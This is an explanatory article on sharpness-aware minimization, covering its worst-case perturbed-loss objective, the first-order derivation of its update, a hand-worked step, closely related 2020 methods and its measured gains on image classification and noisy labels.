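# Sharpness-aware minimization: its perturbed-loss objective, its first-order approximation and its generalisation bound

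## Why is a low training loss not enough?

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a method for training neural networks, introduced by Foret, Kleiner and colleagues at Google in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training data. SAM also requires the loss to stay low when the weights change slightly in any direction.

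### What training does

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The list of all k weights, written w, can be pictured as a point in k-dimensional space. Given a photograph, the network might output a probability for each of ten classes, such as cat or truck, and a loss function scores that output against the right answer. Classification usually uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right class. It is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is one half, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

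The training loss L(w) is the average loss over the n examples in the training set. The population loss is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. Practitioners cannot compute the population loss, so they estimate it using the loss or error rate on a test set held out from training. The generalisation gap is the population (or test) loss minus the training loss. Users of the network care about the population loss, but an algorithm can minimise only the training loss.

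Gradient descent does the minimising. The gradient g is the list of k slopes, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The algorithm therefore steps the opposite way, again and again:

w ← w − ηg

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Computing the exact gradient takes a pass through all n examples, which is too slow for a single step, so in practice each step uses a small random sample called a mini-batch. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) give a typical size of 32 to 512 examples in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. The mini-batch gradient is a noisy estimate of the exact one, and the algorithm that uses it is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

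### Many minima, different test errors

If a straight line passes close to a thousand data points, it will probably pass close to the next one. This prediction depends on having far more data points than adjustable parameters, but modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning that the number of parameters k is larger than the number of training examples n. For example, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with 1,649,402 weights trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, so it has about 33 weights per image.

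Models with the same training loss can make very different predictions on new inputs. For example, a model with two weights might predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and be trained on a single example with inputs (1, 1) and correct answer 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (100, −98). On a new input, (1, 0), these three solutions predict 1, 2 and 100. All three have zero training loss, so we can't use the training loss to choose between them.

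Networks behave in much the same way. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, showed that the weights with the lowest possible loss usually form a continuous surface of dimension k − n, rather than a scatter of isolated points. A later paper, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), spells out the conditions. The theorem needs a smooth network and a squared-error loss, it may need a tiny change to the data, and it allows for the possibility that no perfect fit exists. With b outputs per example the dimension becomes k − bn. Zhang's network meets neither of the first two conditions, but its numbers still give a feel for the scale: 1.65 million weights less 10 × 50,000 leaves a surface of more than 1.1 million dimensions. (Under cross-entropy the loss only approaches zero as the outputs grow, hence the usual phrase "near-zero training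 loss".)

Some minima of the training loss perform no better than guessing on new data. Zhang and colleagues showed this by giving every training image a random label. The network still reached 100% training accuracy, but only 9.78% test accuracy, about what guessing would give. With the true labels and the same optimiser and settings, it also reached 100% training accuracy, but scored 85.75% on the test images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this troubled theorists. The classical account holds that a network generalises well because it can represent only fairly simple functions, and such a network should have failed to fit random labels.

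Two training runs can fit the same labels perfectly and still differ widely in test accuracy. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained ResNet18, a common image network, twice on the correct CIFAR-10 labels with plain SGD. The first run began from random weights, and the second from weights that had already fitted randomly labelled copies of the images. Both runs reached 100% training accuracy, but the first scored 84.8% on the test set and the second 56.0%. The second run's weights hardly moved, because SGD found a perfect fit close to their bad starting point.

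Nobody would start training that way on purpose, and the damage is avoidable. When Liu and colleagues added shifted and flipped copies of the images along with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the two starting points gave 94.7% and 94.2%. Ordinary practice therefore avoids the worst minima, but it does so through the details of the training procedure. A low training loss alone would not rule those minima out.

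### Sharp and flat minima

If the height of the loss at a minimum can't separate good solutions from bad ones, perhaps its shape nearby can. The tool for describing that shape is the second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss after a small change ε to the weights:

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + gᵀε + ½ εᵀHε

The term gᵀε is the slope's contribution to the change in loss, found by multiplying each weight's slope by its change and adding the results. H is the Hessian, the k × k table of second derivatives, which give the rate at which each slope changes as each weight moves. The last term is therefore curvature's contribution. For Zhang's network, H would have 2.7 trillion entries, so researchers work with summaries of it.

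The most useful summaries are the eigenvalues. The Hessian has k special directions at right angles to each other, its eigenvectors, and each comes with a number λ, its eigenvalue, that gives the curvature along it. At a minimum the gradient is zero and the slope term drops out, so moving a distance t along one of these directions raises the loss by about ½λt². A move in a general direction splits into pieces along the eigenvectors, and the rises add. To do the most damage within a fixed distance ρ, then, one spends the whole distance on the direction with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max. The worst loss within distance ρ of a minimum is about

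L(w) + ½ρ²λ_max

as Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2023), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, point out. This holds only at a minimum and only where the quadratic approximation is good. Elsewhere the slope term matters too, and for small moves it dominates.

Substituting the gradient step ε = −ηg into the same expansion shows that the approximate loss is guaranteed to fall if η is below 2/λ_max. Long steps can overshoot in sharply curved regions, where λ_max is large.

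Most eigenvalues of the Hessian at a minimum of an overparameterised network are zero or close to it, because moving along the surface of minima leaves the loss unchanged. Sharpness depends on the remaining directions. Keskar and colleagues found that even around their sharpest solutions, the loss rose steeply only within a small subspace, about 5% of the dimensions in their example.

The picture is easiest in one dimension. Imagine two valleys with their floors at zero loss, a sharp one with λ = 100 and a flat one with λ = 1. Away from the bottom the loss rises like this:

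| Distance from the bottom | Loss in the sharp valley | Loss in the flat valley |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.00125 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.02 |

The training set is only a sample, so the population loss follows a slightly different curve from the training loss. Suppose the population curve is the training curve shifted sideways by 0.1. Training then stops 0.1 away from the bottom of the population curve, which raises the population loss by 0.005 in the flat valley and by 0.5 in the sharp one. A cross-entropy loss of 0.005 corresponds to giving the right class a probability of 99.5%, and a loss of 0.5 corresponds to 61%.

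This intuition assumes that the population loss is a shifted copy of the training loss, but it could be higher everywhere or have a different shape. Flatness doesn't help in the toy model above because, as Zhang and colleagues note, every perfect fit of a linear model has the same curvature. Kaur and colleagues also report ways of lowering λ_max in real networks that don't improve test accuracy.

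### Flat minima before 2020

The idea is much older than SAM. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. They argued that weights need less information to describe at a flat minimum than at a sharp one, because they can be specified less precisely. Their experiments kept weights between −30 and 30. In that range, specifying a weight to within 0.01 takes about 12 bits, and specifying it to within 1 takes about 5. A flat minimum therefore corresponds to a network with a short description, and a long-standing view in statistics is that shorter descriptions that still fit the data generalise better.

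They also built an algorithm, flat minimum search, which adds a penalty for the precision that the weights need. The penalty involves second derivatives, but a shortcut keeps the amount of computation of the same order as for an ordinary gradient. On a noisy two-class problem where the best possible error rate was 9.27%, ten conventionally trained networks ended 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that rate, and ten trained by flat minimum search ended at most 0.25 points above it. The method also predicted the German stock index better on average than competing methods. None of these networks had more than twenty hidden units, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on a network with millions of weights.

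Keskar and colleagues revived the idea that wide minima generalise better when they studied why modern networks trained with large batches tend to do worse on new data. Large batches are useful because many processors can share the work. They trained six networks with batches of 256 and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case, but test accuracy was 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points lower with the large batches in all six networks. They then searched a small box around each solution for the highest training loss they could find. The rise in loss was ten to a hundred times larger, or more, for most of the large-batch solutions than for the small-batch ones. They proposed that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of narrow minima, so the weights settle only in wide ones.

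The experiment does not show that sharpness caused the difference in test accuracy, because batch size changed both and may have done so in separate ways. A larger batch also means fewer training steps for the same number of passes through the data, and *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) argued that longer training can close the gap in test accuracy.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) ran a broader test, comparing 40 quantities that theorists or experimenters had proposed as predictors of the generalisation gap. The study varied seven training choices, including batch size, learning rate, depth and width, with three options for each, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10. It stopped training each network at the same low training loss, so that differences in the loss could not themselves predict the gap. It then scored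 each measure by how well its ranking of the networks matched their ranking by generalisation gap, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical).

A sharpness measure scored highest, at 0.484, which means it put about 74 of every 100 pairs of networks in the right order by generalisation gap. It measures how large a worst-case change to the weights, relative to each weight's size, must be to raise the training error to 10%. The number of weights scored −0.175, because bigger networks tended to have smaller gaps. The sharpness measure also led, with 0.516, on a stricter score that compares only networks differing in one training choice at a time. A measure can do well on the first score by accident. For example, one that tracked only depth would get 0.362 on the first score but 0.11 on the second.

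This is better evidence than six networks, but it is still only a correlation, measured on small image classifiers. The exact measure also mattered a great deal, since a plainer version of worst-case sharpness scored only 0.282. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examined 24 of these measures and found that, in at least one setting, each always predicted the wrong direction of change.

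The natural way to seek flat minima is to minimise the worst loss within a small distance of the weights. Keskar and colleagues wrote down this objective in an appendix but dropped it there because every step would require solving a large optimisation problem. The less computationally demanding remedies they tried, such as augmenting the data, improved large-batch test accuracy but still led to sharp minima. *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models* (Wang and Choromanska, 2025) lists several other approaches: Entropy-SGD adds a term that favours wide valleys, while other methods average the weights over the course of training or add noise to them. Foret and colleagues knew of Entropy-SGD and weight averaging, but still described efficient methods that seek out flat minima and improve generalisation across a range of the best models as "elusive". In 2020 there was still no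 way to minimise the worst nearby loss directly, on a network with millions of weights, using close to the computation of an ordinary gradient step.

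## What does sharpness-aware minimization minimise, and how is its update derived?

Foret and colleagues minimise the worst nearby loss using about as much computation per step as two ordinary gradient steps. They do this by replacing the search for the worst nearby point with a formula and leaving out part of a derivative. The result is ordinary gradient descent, except that each step uses the gradient from a point slightly uphill of the current weights.

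### The objective

SAM looks for the weights w that minimise

[ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ] + λ‖w‖²

Here ε is a change to all k weights at once, and ‖ε‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The bracket is the SAM objective, the highest training loss anywhere within distance ρ of w. The user chooses the perturbation radius ρ, often 0.05. The last term is the usual penalty on large weights, and the user chooses its strength λ too. (This λ has nothing to do with the eigenvalues of the Hessian.)

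The radius limits the length of the whole change, so a change of length 0.05, spread evenly over the 1.65 million weights of Zhang's network, moves each weight by only about 0.00004.

Adding and subtracting L(w) splits the objective into three parts:

[ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) − L(w) ] + L(w) + λ‖w‖²

The bracketed term is the sharpness, meaning how much the loss can rise within distance ρ of the current weights, and the remaining terms are the training loss and the weight penalty. Foret and colleagues chose these terms because they resemble those in a bound they had proved on the population loss. The weight penalty replaces a more complicated function of ‖w‖²/ρ² in that bound.

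The training loss has to stay in the objective because a region can be flat and still have a high loss. The one-dimensional loss ½ax² shows how the objective combines loss and sharpness. The highest loss within ρ of x is at distance |x| + ρ from the minimum, so the SAM objective is ½a(|x| + ρ)². This is still lowest at x = 0, but its value there is ½aρ² instead of 0, and the increase is larger when the minimum is sharper (larger a).

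That can change which of two valleys is lower. Suppose a sharp minimum has curvature 100 and a loss of 0, and a flat minimum has curvature 1 and a loss of 0.05. Ordinary training would favour the sharp one. The worst nearby losses are:

| Radius ρ | Sharp minimum | Flat minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.051 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.055 |

At ρ = 0.1 the flat minimum has a much lower perturbed loss than the sharp one. The two losses are equal when 50ρ² = 0.05 + 0.5ρ², which gives ρ ≈ 0.032, and below that radius the sharp minimum has the lower loss. The radius therefore sets how much extra training loss SAM accepts for a flatter solution, and at ρ = 0 SAM is the same as ordinary training.

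Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2020), in *Regularizing Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Perturbation*, independently proposed the same objective. They describe it as a window of width 2ρ that slides along the loss curve and returns the highest loss inside it. This almost removes valleys much narrower than the window, while wide valleys keep most of their depth.

They also worked out the trade-off for valleys shaped like an upside-down bell curve. Let C be the height of the surrounding plain, A the depth of the valley, and σ its width in the narrowest direction. The lowest value of the SAM objective in that valley is

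C − A exp(−ρ²/2σ²)

For small ρ this agrees with the earlier estimate L(w) + ½ρ²λ_max, because the largest curvature at the bottom of such a valley is A/σ². If ρ = σ, a valley that is 10% shallower than this one has a lower perturbed loss as long as it is at least 13% wider. If ρ = σ/2, it must be about 2.5 times as wide. If ρ is below about 0.46σ, its perturbed loss is higher however wide it is.

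A very large radius causes the opposite problem. At ρ = 3σ, SAM would favour a valley only half as deep if it were 9% wider, giving up a lot of fit for very little flatness. Zheng and colleagues warn that this leads to underfitting. When they varied the radius on CIFAR-10, the final training loss tended to be high at large radii, and the test loss was lowest at a radius of about 0.06.

SAM gives loss and sharpness equal weight, but this balance can be changed. Yue, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Revisited*, multiply the sharpness by γ/(1 − γ), so that γ = ½ gives SAM and a larger γ puts more weight on flatness. They tested this on a loss function with two parameters and two minima, a sharp one with a loss of 0.28 and a flat one with a loss of 0.36. From the same starting point and with ρ = 2, SAM and the version with γ = 0.6 both ended in the sharp minimum,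 while the version with γ = 0.95 reached the flat one.

The SAM objective explains all three results. By the quadratic approximation, the sharpness at the sharp minimum is about 0.01 at that radius, too little to offset the 0.08 gap in loss. SAM will therefore sometimes choose the sharper of two minima even when it works as intended. With γ = 0.95, the sharpness is multiplied by 19, which raises the total to about 0.46 at the sharp minimum and about 0.39 at the flat one.

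### The worst nearby point

The objective contains a maximisation over millions of dimensions, which has no formula, and training would have to solve it again at every step. Foret and colleagues simplified it by treating the loss as a straight slope within the radius:

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + gᵀε

This is the Taylor expansion from before without its curvature term. L(w) does not depend on ε, so the task is to make gᵀε as large as possible with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the product gᵀε can't exceed the product of the two lengths:

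gᵀε ≤ ‖g‖ ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ‖g‖

Both inequalities become equalities when ε points the same way as g and has the full length ρ. The solution is therefore

ε̂ = ρ g/‖g‖

The one-step perturbation ε̂ is the gradient g rescaled to length ρ, and w + ε̂ is the ascent point. The predicted rise in the loss is ρ‖g‖, so under this approximation the sharpness at w is the gradient norm times the radius.

The formula gives the exact best perturbation for the first-order approximation of the loss. *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) points out that it is generally not the best once the curvature term is included, because the best direction then depends on the Hessian H as well as the gradient g. Experiments are needed to determine how much this matters in real networks.

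Foret and colleagues solved a slightly more general problem, in which the limit on ε uses any p-norm. The p-norm of a vector raises the size of each entry to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. Setting p = 2 gives the ordinary length, and p = ∞ gives the size of the largest entry. Each p has a partner q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and the q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, then gives

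gᵀε ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖ε‖_p ≤ ρ‖g‖_q

The perturbation that reaches this limit has entries

ε̂ᵢ = ρ sign(gᵢ) |gᵢ|^(q−1) / (‖g‖_q^q)^(1/p)

For p = 2, q is also 2 and the formula reduces to ρg/‖g‖. For p = ∞, q is 1, the powers of |gᵢ| disappear, and what remains is ρ sign(g): every weight with a non-zero slope moves by exactly ρ, uphill. For p = 1 the whole change goes to the weight with the steepest slope. With g = (3, 4) and ρ = 0.1, the three cases look like this:

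| Norm | Perturbation | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | (0, 0.1) | 0.4 |
| p = 2 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.5 |
| p = ∞ | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.7 |

The same ρ allows perturbations of very different sizes under different norms. In a network with k weights, the p = ∞ perturbation has ordinary length ρ√k, which is about 64 for Zhang's network at ρ = 0.05. Foret and colleagues trained a wide ResNet, another common image network, on CIFAR-10 with p = 2, with p = ∞, and with random perturbations of a fixed length. Both gradient-based versions beat the random one on test accuracy, and p = 2 did best. This comparison covers only one network on one dataset, but p = 2 has been the standard choice since, and SAM without further description means p = 2.

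Other neighbourhoods need only a change to the linear problem. Kim, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fisher SAM*, argue that distance between weights is the wrong measure, because two distant sets of weights can give nearly the same predictions. They allow any ε for which εᵀFε ≤ ρ², where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the predicted probabilities change as the weights change. The neighbourhood becomes an ellipsoid, and the solution becomes

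ε̂ = ρ F⁻¹g / √(gᵀF⁻¹g)

If F is the identity matrix, this reduces to SAM's perturbation. F has the same dimensions as the Hessian, so in practice the method uses only its diagonal, estimated from the squared mini-batch gradient.

### From the perturbation to the update

Putting ε̂ back into the objective gives the one-step loss, L(w + ε̂(w)). Training needs its gradient with respect to w. The weights appear in it twice, once directly and once inside ε̂, because moving w changes the gradient g and therefore the perturbation. The chain rule gives one term for each:

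∇[L(w + ε̂(w))] = ∇L(w + ε̂) + Jᵀ ∇L(w + ε̂)

Here ∇L(w + ε̂) is the ordinary gradient of the training loss, taken at the ascent point. J is the Jacobian of the perturbation, a k × k table that shows how each entry of ε̂ changes as each weight changes:

J = (ρ/‖g‖) (I − ggᵀ/‖g‖²) H

The rightmost factor, H, converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the gradient. The middle factor removes the part of that change that lies along g, because that part changes only the length of g, not its direction. The factor ρ/‖g‖ rescales the result.

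Computing the Jacobian term does not require writing out H. It needs only the product of H with a vector, which the standard software libraries can calculate directly, and Foret and colleagues describe the full calculation as tractable. They dropped the term anyway to save time, which leaves

∇(SAM objective) ≈ ∇L(w + ε̂)

Dropping the term amounts to treating the perturbation as a fixed vector while differentiating, which is how *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) describes it.

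Omitting the Jacobian term is likely to be harmless when ε̂ is close to the true worst perturbation. At the exact maximum, small changes to ε that stay within the radius do not change the loss to first order. The effect of w on the worst ε therefore contributes nothing to the gradient, and the gradient of the exact SAM objective is the ordinary gradient at the worst nearby point, provided there is only one such point. The Jacobian term is non-zero only because the one-step perturbation is not exactly the worst one. Whether this matters in trained networks has to be measured.

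### The algorithm

With SGD as the underlying optimiser, the whole method is short:

```
choose starting weights w, learning rate η and radius ρ
repeat until training ends:
    draw a mini-batch B from the training set
    g  ← gradient of the loss on B, at w
    ε  ← ρ g / (‖g‖ + 1e-12)
    g' ← gradient of the loss on B, at w + ε
    w  ← w − η g'
```

The last line starts from w rather than w + ε because SAM goes to the ascent point only to measure the gradient there. David Samuel's PyTorch version, reproduced in the documentation of the machine-learning library Towhee, stores a copy of the weights, moves uphill, and returns to the stored copy before updating. The weight penalty sits outside the maximum, so its gradient, 2λw, is computed at the original weights and included in the last line.

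SAM changes only the gradient that the optimiser receives, so any gradient-based optimiser can replace SGD. Yue and colleagues describe a general version that passes g′ to SGD with momentum (which averages recent gradients) or to Adam (which also adjusts the step size for each weight).

SAM computes both gradients on the same mini-batch. Si and Yun (2023), in *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima*, distinguish this from a version that draws an independent sample for each gradient, which is easier to analyse but is not what Foret and colleagues ran. Using the same mini-batch slightly changes what SAM minimises. Each mini-batch gets its own worst perturbation, so SAM minimises the average of these worst-case losses. That average can never be lower than the worst-case loss for the whole training set, because no single perturbation can raise a batch's loss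 above that batch's own worst case.

Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which computes the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the slopes. SAM needs two of each per step, so it takes about twice as much computation as SGD. Zheng and colleagues measured about 1.8 times the training time for their version, perhaps because some of the work in a step, such as loading the data, does not double. To reduce this, MosaicML's Composer library has a setting that applies SAM only every few steps. Applying it every fifth step would take about 1.2 times as much computation as SGD.

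**Gradients near zero.** The formula for ε̂ divides by ‖g‖, so it is undefined when the gradient is exactly zero, and the pseudocode adds 10⁻¹² to the denominator to avoid this. Samuel's code, Composer and *Surrogate Gap Minimization Improves Sharpness-Aware Training* (Zhuang et al., 2022) use the same value. The constant has almost no effect unless the gradient is extremely small. With a gradient of length 10⁻⁶, the perturbation's length falls short of ρ by one part in a million, and it shrinks to half of ρ only when the gradient's length is 10⁻¹².

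When the gradient is exactly zero, the perturbation is zero and the weights don't move. The one-step loss then equals the ordinary loss, even though the true worst loss near a minimum is higher by about ½ρ²λ_max. An optimiser using noisy mini-batches will almost never land exactly on such a point.

SAM divides the gradient g by its norm ‖g‖, so its perturbation has length ρ however small the gradient becomes. Some theoretical work studies a simpler method that skips this division and uses ε = ρg. Its perturbation shrinks to zero as the weights approach a minimum, so the method ends up behaving like ordinary gradient descent.

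Si and Yun illustrate the difference with the loss (xy − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the curve xy = 1. The steepest curvature on the curve is 2(x² + y²) at each point, which is 8.5 at (2, 0.5) and 4 at (1, 1). Gradient descent and the simpler method stop at a nearby point on the curve, while SAM reaches the curve and then moves along it towards (1, 1). Dai, Ahn and Sra (2023), in *The Crucial Role of Normalization in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, attribute this drift to the division by ‖g‖ and find that the division also makes the algorithm more stable.

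Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs using running averages of the mean and variance seen in training. SAM's second forward pass uses temporary weights at the ascent point, so it would mix the wrong statistics into those averages. The instructions for Samuel's code, carried by the software index Ecosyste.ms, suggest updating the averages only in the first pass.

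### One step worked by hand

Take a loss with two weights, x and y:

L = ½(10x² + y²)

This is a valley with ten times as much curvature in the x direction (λ = 10) as in the y direction (λ = 1). We start at w = (0.1, 1), where the loss is 0.55, and set ρ = η = 0.1.

1. The gradient is (10x, y) = (1, 1), and its length is √2 ≈ 1.414.
2. The one-step perturbation is 0.1 × (1, 1)/1.414 ≈ (0.071, 0.071).
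3. The ascent point is about (0.171, 1.071), where the loss is about 0.719.
4. The gradient at the ascent point is about (1.707, 1.071).
5. SAM subtracts 0.1 times this gradient from the original weights and arrives at about (−0.071, 0.893).

Plain gradient descent would subtract 0.1 × (1, 1) and arrive at (0, 0.9), where the loss is 0.405. The loss after SAM's step is about 0.424, so SAM reduces the ordinary loss slightly less in this step.

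The two slopes at the starting point are equal, but moving uphill raises the x slope by 71% and the y slope by only 7%. On any quadratic bowl, SAM multiplies the part of the gradient along each eigenvector by

1 + ρλ/‖g‖

where λ is the curvature in that direction. Here that gives 1 + 0.1 × 10/1.414 ≈ 1.707 for x and 1 + 0.1 × 1/1.414 ≈ 1.071 for y. Curvature therefore does affect the update, although the formula for the perturbation ignores it, because the gradient at the ascent point has already changed with the curvature along the way.

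The multiplier also grows as the gradient gets shorter, so SAM differs most from gradient descent near a minimum. In this example, SAM overshoots the valley floor in the x direction, while gradient descent lands exactly on it. SAM's second step crosses back over the floor to about (0.062, 0.796), while gradient descent moves along it to (0, 0.81).

Over many steps this can change where training ends up. The documentation of Optax, a library of optimisers for Google's JAX software, includes a small demonstration on a loss with two holes of equal depth:

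L = −exp(−(x − 2)² − y²) − exp(−x² − 100y²)

The loss is about −1.02 at the bottom of both holes, but the steepest curvature is about 200 in the hole near (0, 0) and about 6 in the one near (2, 0). The highest loss within a radius of 0.1 is about −0.39 around the sharp hole and −1.00 around the flat one, so the SAM objective is clearly lower at the flat one. Starting from (−0.4, −0.4), SGD, SGD with momentum and Adam all got stuck in the sharp hole. The SAM versions of all three reached the flat one, although the version with Adam took four uphill steps per update instead of one.

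This two-weight problem has an extreme contrast in curvature. It confirms that the update can achieve its objective, but it doesn't show how often a similar choice arises in real networks.

### Near-identical methods from the same year

Two other groups published almost the same algorithm in 2020. The first was Wu and colleagues (2020), whose *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* appeared about six months before SAM. They studied adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered very slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the network on such inputs. This defence works much better on the training images than on new ones, and Wu and colleagues found that this gap was smaller when the loss was flatter around the weights.

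Their method therefore perturbs both the inputs and the weights:

min over w of max over v of the average over examples of [ max over altered inputs of the loss at w + v ]

For each mini-batch, the method first builds the altered images, then moves the weights uphill along the normalised gradient, takes the gradient there, and returns to the original weights before updating. This is SAM's update except for the altered inputs and the radius. The method limits the change in each layer to a fraction of the norm of that layer's weights, because a network with ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) computes the same function if one layer's weights are multiplied by 10 and the next layer's are divided by 10. A fixed radius would treat these equivalent networks differently.

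The method raised accuracy on adversarial CIFAR-10 test images from 52.79% to 55.39%. It added only about 8% to the training time, because adversarial training already needs ten passes to build the adversarial images. Random weight perturbations had to be about 200 times larger to flatten the loss about as much, and at that size they made the network hard to train.

Zheng and colleagues, who published in the same month as Foret and colleagues, also applied the idea to ordinary training. Their perturbation is ζg, where ζ is a second learning rate, and they shorten it to length ρ if it is longer. It therefore matches SAM's perturbation when the gradient is longer than ρ/ζ and shrinks with the gradient below that threshold. The threshold was 0.5 in the settings they used for both of their main networks.

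On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, the method cut the test error of a VGG16 network from 27.84% to 25.60%, averaged over ten runs. Random perturbations with the same radius of 0.1 left it at 27.81%. This is to be expected because a random direction in a space with millions of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The slope in a typical random direction is only about 1/√k of the slope along the gradient, where k is the number of dimensions, which is less than a thousandth for a network the size of Zhang's.

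Foret and colleagues considered *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Sun and colleagues, perhaps the closest paper to their own. Sun and colleagues give the same kind of formula for the worst perturbation under a p-norm limit, but also cap how many weights may change. They used the formula to find out how easily corrupted weights break a network. Foret and colleagues started from a generalisation bound and tested their method on a much wider range of image tasks.

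## How much does it improve test performance?

On image classification, SAM usually lowers test error by between a few tenths of a percentage point and five points, but each step takes twice the computation. The gain is far larger when many training labels are wrong, and it disappears when SAM is used to train a language model from scratch.

### The 2020 experiments

Foret and colleagues replaced the optimiser in existing image models with SAM. They chose ρ from six values between 0.01 and 0.5, using a tenth of the training set as held-out data. Because SAM computes two gradients per step, they let each CIFAR run without SAM train for up to twice as many epochs (passes through the training data) and kept its better result. They trained each model five times and averaged the results.

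A wide ResNet (WideResNet-28-10), trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100 with only shifted and flipped images, had a test error of 16.5% with SAM and 18.8% with SGD. SAM therefore removed about one error in eight. The size of the gain depended on how much the training recipe already did against overfitting. For PyramidNet, a larger network, the CIFAR-100 errors were:

| Training recipe | SGD | SAM |
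|---|---|---|
| Shifted and flipped images | 19.7% | 14.6% |
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen image distortions) | 14.6% | 11.6% |
| AutoAugment and ShakeDrop (random noise inside the network) | 10.6% | 10.3% |

The last figure set a record for CIFAR-100 without extra data, but SAM contributed only 0.3 points to it.

On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a 152-layer ResNet trained for 200 epochs had an error of 18.5% with SAM and 20.3% without. This comparison gives SAM twice the computation. Setting each SAM run against a standard run with twice the epochs is fairer:

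| Network | SAM, 100 epochs | Standard, 200 epochs | SAM, 200 epochs | Standard, 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5% | 22.3% | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 20.2% | 20.9% | 19.4% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 19.2% | 20.3% | 18.5% | 20.9% |

The smallest network gained nothing from SAM on the short schedule, because using the extra computation for more epochs of standard training worked slightly better. On the long schedule, SAM improved all three networks. Standard training had stopped improving by then, and the two larger networks had begun to overfit, while results with SAM kept improving up to 400 epochs. SAM is therefore a good use of computation once standard training stops improving.

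Foret and colleagues also fine-tuned two large pretrained networks, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. SAM lowered the error on all nine datasets for both networks. With the smaller network, EfficientNet-b7, the error fell from 1.16% to 0.63% on a set of flower photographs and from 7.68% to 7.44% on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet results are less convincing because the baseline errors, 15.3% and 11.8%, equal the networks' published errors before fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

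### Wrong labels

The largest gains came from a test in which Foret and colleagues randomly changed some of the CIFAR-10 training labels and left the test labels correct. With 40% of the training labels changed, a 32-layer ResNet reached 93.4% test accuracy with SAM and 68.8% with SGD. MentorMix, a method designed for wrong labels, reached 94.2%.

Most of that gap reflects how badly SGD does when it trains for too long. A network usually learns the correct labels first, because they agree with one another, and memorises the wrong ones later. Its test accuracy therefore peaks partway through training and then falls. *ASAM* (2021), which introduced a variant of SAM that scales the perturbation to the size of each weight, contains the same test on a network of the same type, but lists the highest test accuracy that each run reached:

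| Labels changed | SGD, 2020 test | SAM, 2020 test | SGD, best point | SAM, best point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8% | 95.1% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 93.4% | 87.7% | 90.6% |
| 60% | 48.2% | 90.5% | 82.5% | 86.6% |
| 80% | 26.2% | 77.9% | 68.4% | 69.9% |

At 40% the advantage shrinks from 24.6 points to 2.9. But choosing the best point by test accuracy overstates the accuracy of both methods. In practice, stopping SGD at the right moment also requires some reliably labelled data.

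SAM's advantage over SGD can still be large at peak test accuracy. In *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) changed 30% of the CIFAR-10 labels, used no data augmentation, and computed SAM's perturbation separately for each training example. The best test accuracy was 69.5% with SAM and 52.5% with SGD. Since the peak comes long before the training loss converges, they argue that the flatness of the final minimum can't explain the result.

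Their explanation starts by splitting the gradient for one example into two factors:

gradient = (error factor) × (output gradient)

The error factor measures how much probability the network gives to wrong classes. The output gradient measures how the network's output changes with each weight. SAM computes both factors at the ascent point, and either could be the one that improves test performance.

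In a linear model the output gradient is just the input x, which doesn't depend on the weights, so SAM can act only through the error factor. For two classes, it multiplies an example's gradient by

σ(−z + ρ‖x‖) / σ(−z), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

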